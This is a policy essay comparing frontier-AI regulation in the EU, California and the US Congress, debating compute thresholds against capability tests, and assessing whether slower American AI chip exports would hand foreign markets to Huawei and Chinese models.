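| White House Accord | Companies that agreed to it | Voluntary | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Discussion draft in Congress | About 18 months after enactment, for most measures |

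Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but the proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

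EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 32 months later. That delay is longer than the 24 months the Carnegie model gives for getting an American data centre running, but shorter than the 42 months it gives for Germany. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling at the rate RAND reported, it fell sixteen-fold over those 32 months.

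California's rules took effect much sooner, about three months after the governor signed the law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. At the rents in the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt data centre earns that much in under four hours, so publicity may worry a large developer more than the fine.

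Illinois has also passed a frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. It considers this the right start for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the Californian law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Under the law, companies provide evidence now so that legislators can write better rules later. That works only if the reports cover the models that matter, which is another reason to keep the threshold up to date.

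In November, California officials recommended going further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They proposed state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They also want the state to be able to limit how much AI systems work on designing their own successors.

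The only federal arrangement in operation is voluntary. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have those standards to check against.

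Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, whereas the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

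Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. The builders of the Amazon–Anthropic cluster in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts running in that time, and at Emberson's rate, the world's AI compute would grow about sixfold over the same period. If Congress passed the bill on the first day of 2027, most of it would apply from July 2028, about five months before an average American site approved this month would open. Many sites already under construction would open before the measures applied.

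Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would override for three years state laws on developing AI models. This could remove state rules before federal ones are ready.

Delaying rules on models does less damage than delaying rules on chip exports, because a new law can still apply to models already in use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off within hours. The exception is a model whose weights someone has published or stolen.

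### Should rules follow capabilities instead?

Many critics of compute thresholds say the law should be based on what a model can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays some of Kaplan's evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well after their main training run, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o only 127. Most of the difference came from later reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either and scores 137, so a limit based on text prediction would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

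OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by how well their models predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to that proposal. Some people defend replacing compute with this measure. An employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), called it "directionally much better than just compute" because it reflects gains in efficiency.

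Kaplan would rather combine a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the laboratories to check the results. This combination is a better guide to danger than a count of computing operations, but a developer can't know a model's score until it has trained the model. The tests also depend on access that the developer controls.

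Rules on particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or medicine, avoid the need to predict what a model can do. They work less well against someone who secretly uses a model to plan an attack, since the authorities may find out only afterwards.

Outsiders can check hardware more easily than they can check a model's capabilities. California's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, calls for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that other people can verify. Training compute meets these criteria better than any capability score does.

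*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an inspector could check compliance. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, and the inspector verifies samples of it, for example by repeating some of the work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 25,000 H100s has 219 million chip-hours in a year. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the operator has to account for at least 68 per cent of its chips' time. For a run of 10^25 operations, it has to account for 97 per cent. If officials lower a threshold to keep up with better algorithms, they also make compliance with it harder to verify.

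Lower thresholds also increase the number of sites that may need checking. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could train a large model together. BackslashN calls Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a cluster too small to attract attention might soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but may leave out the strongest. The effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has established.

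Training thresholds also don't limit the computing power used for experiments or for running finished models, a gap that matters more as data centres multiply. The 25,000 H100s in these examples are less than 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute as of January 2026. If training a leading model takes no more than that many chips for four months, most new chips will run experiments or finished models.

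SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). From April 2027, it would cap the share of compute they devote to such research. It would also require them to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research.

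Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations. The bill's double trigger would meet much of Sacks's objection, since few start-ups spend $1 billion a year on research. It would also cover a rich laboratory with no revenue. But officials would have to distinguish research from serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their compute, which would be a start. An inspector can count the chips, but would need the laboratory's internal records to check that division.

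## Whether slower exports would hand the market to China

Many supporters of fast chip exports accept that American oversight is weak, but they think slower exports would weaken it further. They argue that buyers who can't get American chips would buy Chinese ones. American companies would then lose income and influence, and American officials would have no licence conditions to enforce on those chips.

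Officials who promote American exports believe that slowing them would hand the market to China. In the Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that continued American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. His colleague David Fogel called the contest with China "a race America has to win", according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in May 2025 that controls on sales to China had failed because they spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

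Several researchers agree, at least in part, that slower exports would hand the market to China. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* calls for American AI to become the global default, under strict security rules. Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) warns of a repeat of what happened with 5G mobile networks, with Chinese equipment embedded in critical systems across the developing world.

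Slower American exports would hand the market to China only if China has chips to spare, buyers prefer those chips to waiting for American ones, and the United States would find it hard to win the buyers back.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump turned this argument into policy in July 2025 with an executive order that created the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, companies form consortia to offer foreign buyers a "full stack" of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the terms exclude Chinese companies and technologies.

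American diplomats present the chosen packages to foreign governments as a menu. Selected consortia also get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Each consortium still has to find a buyer, because selection does not come with a contract, as Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out.

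The programme itself has been slow. The Commerce Department was due to call for proposals by 21 October 2025, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, but did so only on 1 April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Companies then submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), about three times as many as officials had expected. On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies, and put "SI", for "super intelligence", in the programme's name. A second track, for single deals that need only part of the stack, opened on 30 November.

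It is too early to judge the programme by its sales, but its first project was not encouraging. Just Security reports that the project was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already buys from American companies. The article argues that officials should ask whether federal support changes the outcome, and that the programme risks taking credit for deals companies would have closed anyway.

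Federal money is also limited. IFP calculates that the two likely lenders can provide about $305 billion over six years for all projects, including energy and transport. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

The Commerce Department named the consortia on the same day that BIS filed its rule requiring licences for Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries. IFP had recommended Brazil and Indonesia as priority markets for the programme. The rule exempts many American-owned buyers, which reduces the conflict between the two policies. In countries that are not close allies, IFP also prefers cloud services run by American companies, because the operator can check customers and cut them off. However, a Brazilian company that wants to own its chips now faces a licence requirement even as it is encouraged to buy.

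### Can China supply the chips?

China makes very few AI chips compared with the United States. The Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts China's 2025 output at 1 to 4 per cent of American production. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei's 2026 production will equal the computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. China's share of the world's installed compute is larger than its share of production because it has bought and smuggled in American chips.

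A shortage of memory is one reason for the low output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

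These forecasts assume that controls on memory and chip-making equipment hold. They would be too low if China found a better way to make memory, or if foreign suppliers sold it more equipment. Estimates of Huawei's current output also differ by a factor of four or more, but Huawei is far behind even on the highest estimate.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage at a single site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, estimated the power supply from the cooling, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has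 only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

By the same figures, Huawei would find it hard to replace a large order of American chips. G42 and HUMAIN, for example, each won approval to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. At Cottier and Bye's rate of 2.5 H100s for each chip of that generation, a full order equals about 87,500 H100s, slightly more than the whole Horinger site. Huawei's 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so matching the order would take about 115,000 of them, roughly an eighth of all Huawei had sold by March 2026.

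China can compete for small orders, such as a ministry's first AI system, long before it can supply a gigawatt campus. Huawei would need only 50,000 chips to send 1,000 to each of fifty governments. According to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), Huawei and Alibaba already market "AI in a box" packages of chips, cloud services and trained models to less experienced buyers.

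### Have buyers switched?

Huawei has looked for customers abroad, but there is little sign that it has sold them many AI chips. In June 2026 it was considering Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September, the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) said it was also exploring Malaysia and Egypt. Four days later, Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that Huawei had put its worldwide plans on hold.

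Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems, each containing many chips, to over 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that the company did not name the customers or break down the shipments, so the total does not confirm any exports. Demand in China is strong. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one site, and Huawei recently raised the price of that chip model by 60 per cent.

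The best-documented foreign buyers chose to wait. G42 waited up to fourteen months for its first batch of chips. It had earlier removed its Huawei equipment, which shows that a Huawei customer can return to American suppliers, at least when it is rich and wants something Huawei can't supply. But G42 had good reason to expect approval, so its wait is weaker evidence of what a buyer would do after a firm refusal.

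Surveys of exporters are weaker evidence. Zheng's article on the US-China Business Council's survey argues that licensing delays are eroding American competitiveness, but the survey reflects exporters' views and covers many kinds of goods sold to China. A lost sale of industrial equipment in Shanghai doesn't show that a Brazilian data centre would choose Huawei's chips over Nvidia's. Firms told CSIS that they had lost business to delays, which is a real cost even if no Chinese chip maker gained from it.

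Buyers would also lose much less from a short delay than from switching to Huawei's chips. In the Carnegie model, opening three months late costs an American site less than 2 per cent of its value. A buyer who filled the same site with Huawei's 910Cs would get less than a third of the computing power per chip. Huawei or the Chinese government could offset some of that with lower prices, but Huawei has little reason to discount chips it can sell at home. Buyers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

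Some dissatisfied buyers choose neither the US nor China. France spent years arguing over whether the US government could access health data on Microsoft's cloud, then moved the data to a French provider. Just Security uses the case to warn that US-branded packages may put off governments that fear dependence.

### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese companies can win users abroad without exporting chips. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a company in Jakarta can download them and run the model on Nvidia hardware. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and its peers also still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, but use more Chinese chips to run them. Lawfare puts recent Chinese models only a few months behind American ones.

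Selling more American chips does not guarantee that buyers will use American AI. IFP warns that if American companies sell only the hardware, Chinese companies could supply the software that runs on it. An American-run cloud service gives American companies a better chance of selling their models too, although its customers may still prefer a free Chinese model.

American policy has also given users a reason to want models they can download. According to Lawfare, the US government used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later. The government could not have cut off access to a model already running on a customer's own machines. Faster chip exports would not remove this advantage of Chinese open models.

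### China's draft export controls

China may restrict its own exports. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for exports of open-source technology.

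The draft would therefore do little to stop people from downloading models that Chinese developers have already published. It could matter more to a foreign government that wants a private copy of a leading Chinese model in its own data centre, or help building a large cluster. That government would need Beijing's permission, and might worry as much about China cutting it off as about the United States doing so.

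The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely, and the list may change before it becomes final. Until then, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Registering is easier than getting a licence, so the immediate effect on Chinese sales is probably small.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

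Critics of export controls say they hand the market to Chinese firms, and the evidence for this is stronger inside China than outside it. Since October 2022 Washington has barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there, and Huawei has gained many of Nvidia's Chinese customers. The Russian site ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026) that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. The extra income can pay for research, and the new customers help Huawei improve its software.

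Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute who supports the controls, replies that China also built strong industries in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, where it faced no comparable controls. His examples show that China seeks self-reliance anyway, but controls could still affect how quickly it gets there. More tellingly, he testified that China had received none of Nvidia's H200s by April 2026, months after Washington agreed to allow some sales. He suggests that Chinese officials may have wanted their laboratories to rely on Huawei. If so, allowing American sales would not necessarily take customers from Huawei.

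The ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China gives Huawei more customers, but limits on memory and chip-making equipment restrict how many chips it can make. So far the limits on production appear to matter more, since Huawei can't meet demand.

Large chip sales to China could help Chinese companies compete abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. It warns that China could then build AI data centres around the world. Huawei would also have more chips to export, because the imports would meet some of the demand at home. These points don't justify delaying sales to Malaysia or Brazil, where buyers have no large domestic chip maker.

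### Refusing, delaying or attaching conditions

People who argue against waiting often fail to distinguish between a government refusing a sale, delaying it, and allowing it with conditions on security and use. Each of these policies has a fairly close precedent.

| Policy | Closest precedent | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Nvidia's best chips and Chinese buyers since 2022 | Bought from Huawei, used smugglers or rented chips abroad |
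| Delaying | G42 and HUMAIN after May 2025 | Waited for American chips |
| Attaching conditions | The Saudi university KAUST, and G42 before July 2026 | Accepted the conditions |

The argument that buyers would switch to Chinese chips is strongest if the United States keeps refusing to export its own. Even then, a country outside China that wanted tens of thousands of chips would struggle to get them from Huawei for the next few years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that excessive control would cut American companies off from major markets and probably slow AI development. Both would happen even if no buyer switched to Huawei.

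A delay does less damage if the buyer knows when it will end. After eight months without an answer, a buyer may reasonably expect a refusal and plan for it. A fixed review period of two or three months would give officials time to check a new operator without creating that uncertainty, if BIS had enough staff to meet the deadline.

For large orders, the evidence best supports attaching conditions to exports, because Huawei's shortage gives Washington a strong bargaining position. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Several supporters of faster exports also want conditions. IFP recommends customer checks, cybersecurity standards and measures against smuggling when a package gives a foreign country direct access to a large amount of compute. Carnegie suggests using chips as leverage in deals with countries that could side with either the United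 States or China.

The Gulf precedents may not apply to poorer countries that want only a few hundred chips. Huawei could fill such an order, and an audit might cost a lot relative to the hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. An exemption of that size would protect the sales that China is best placed to take, but officials would have to watch for smugglers splitting a large order among many small buyers.
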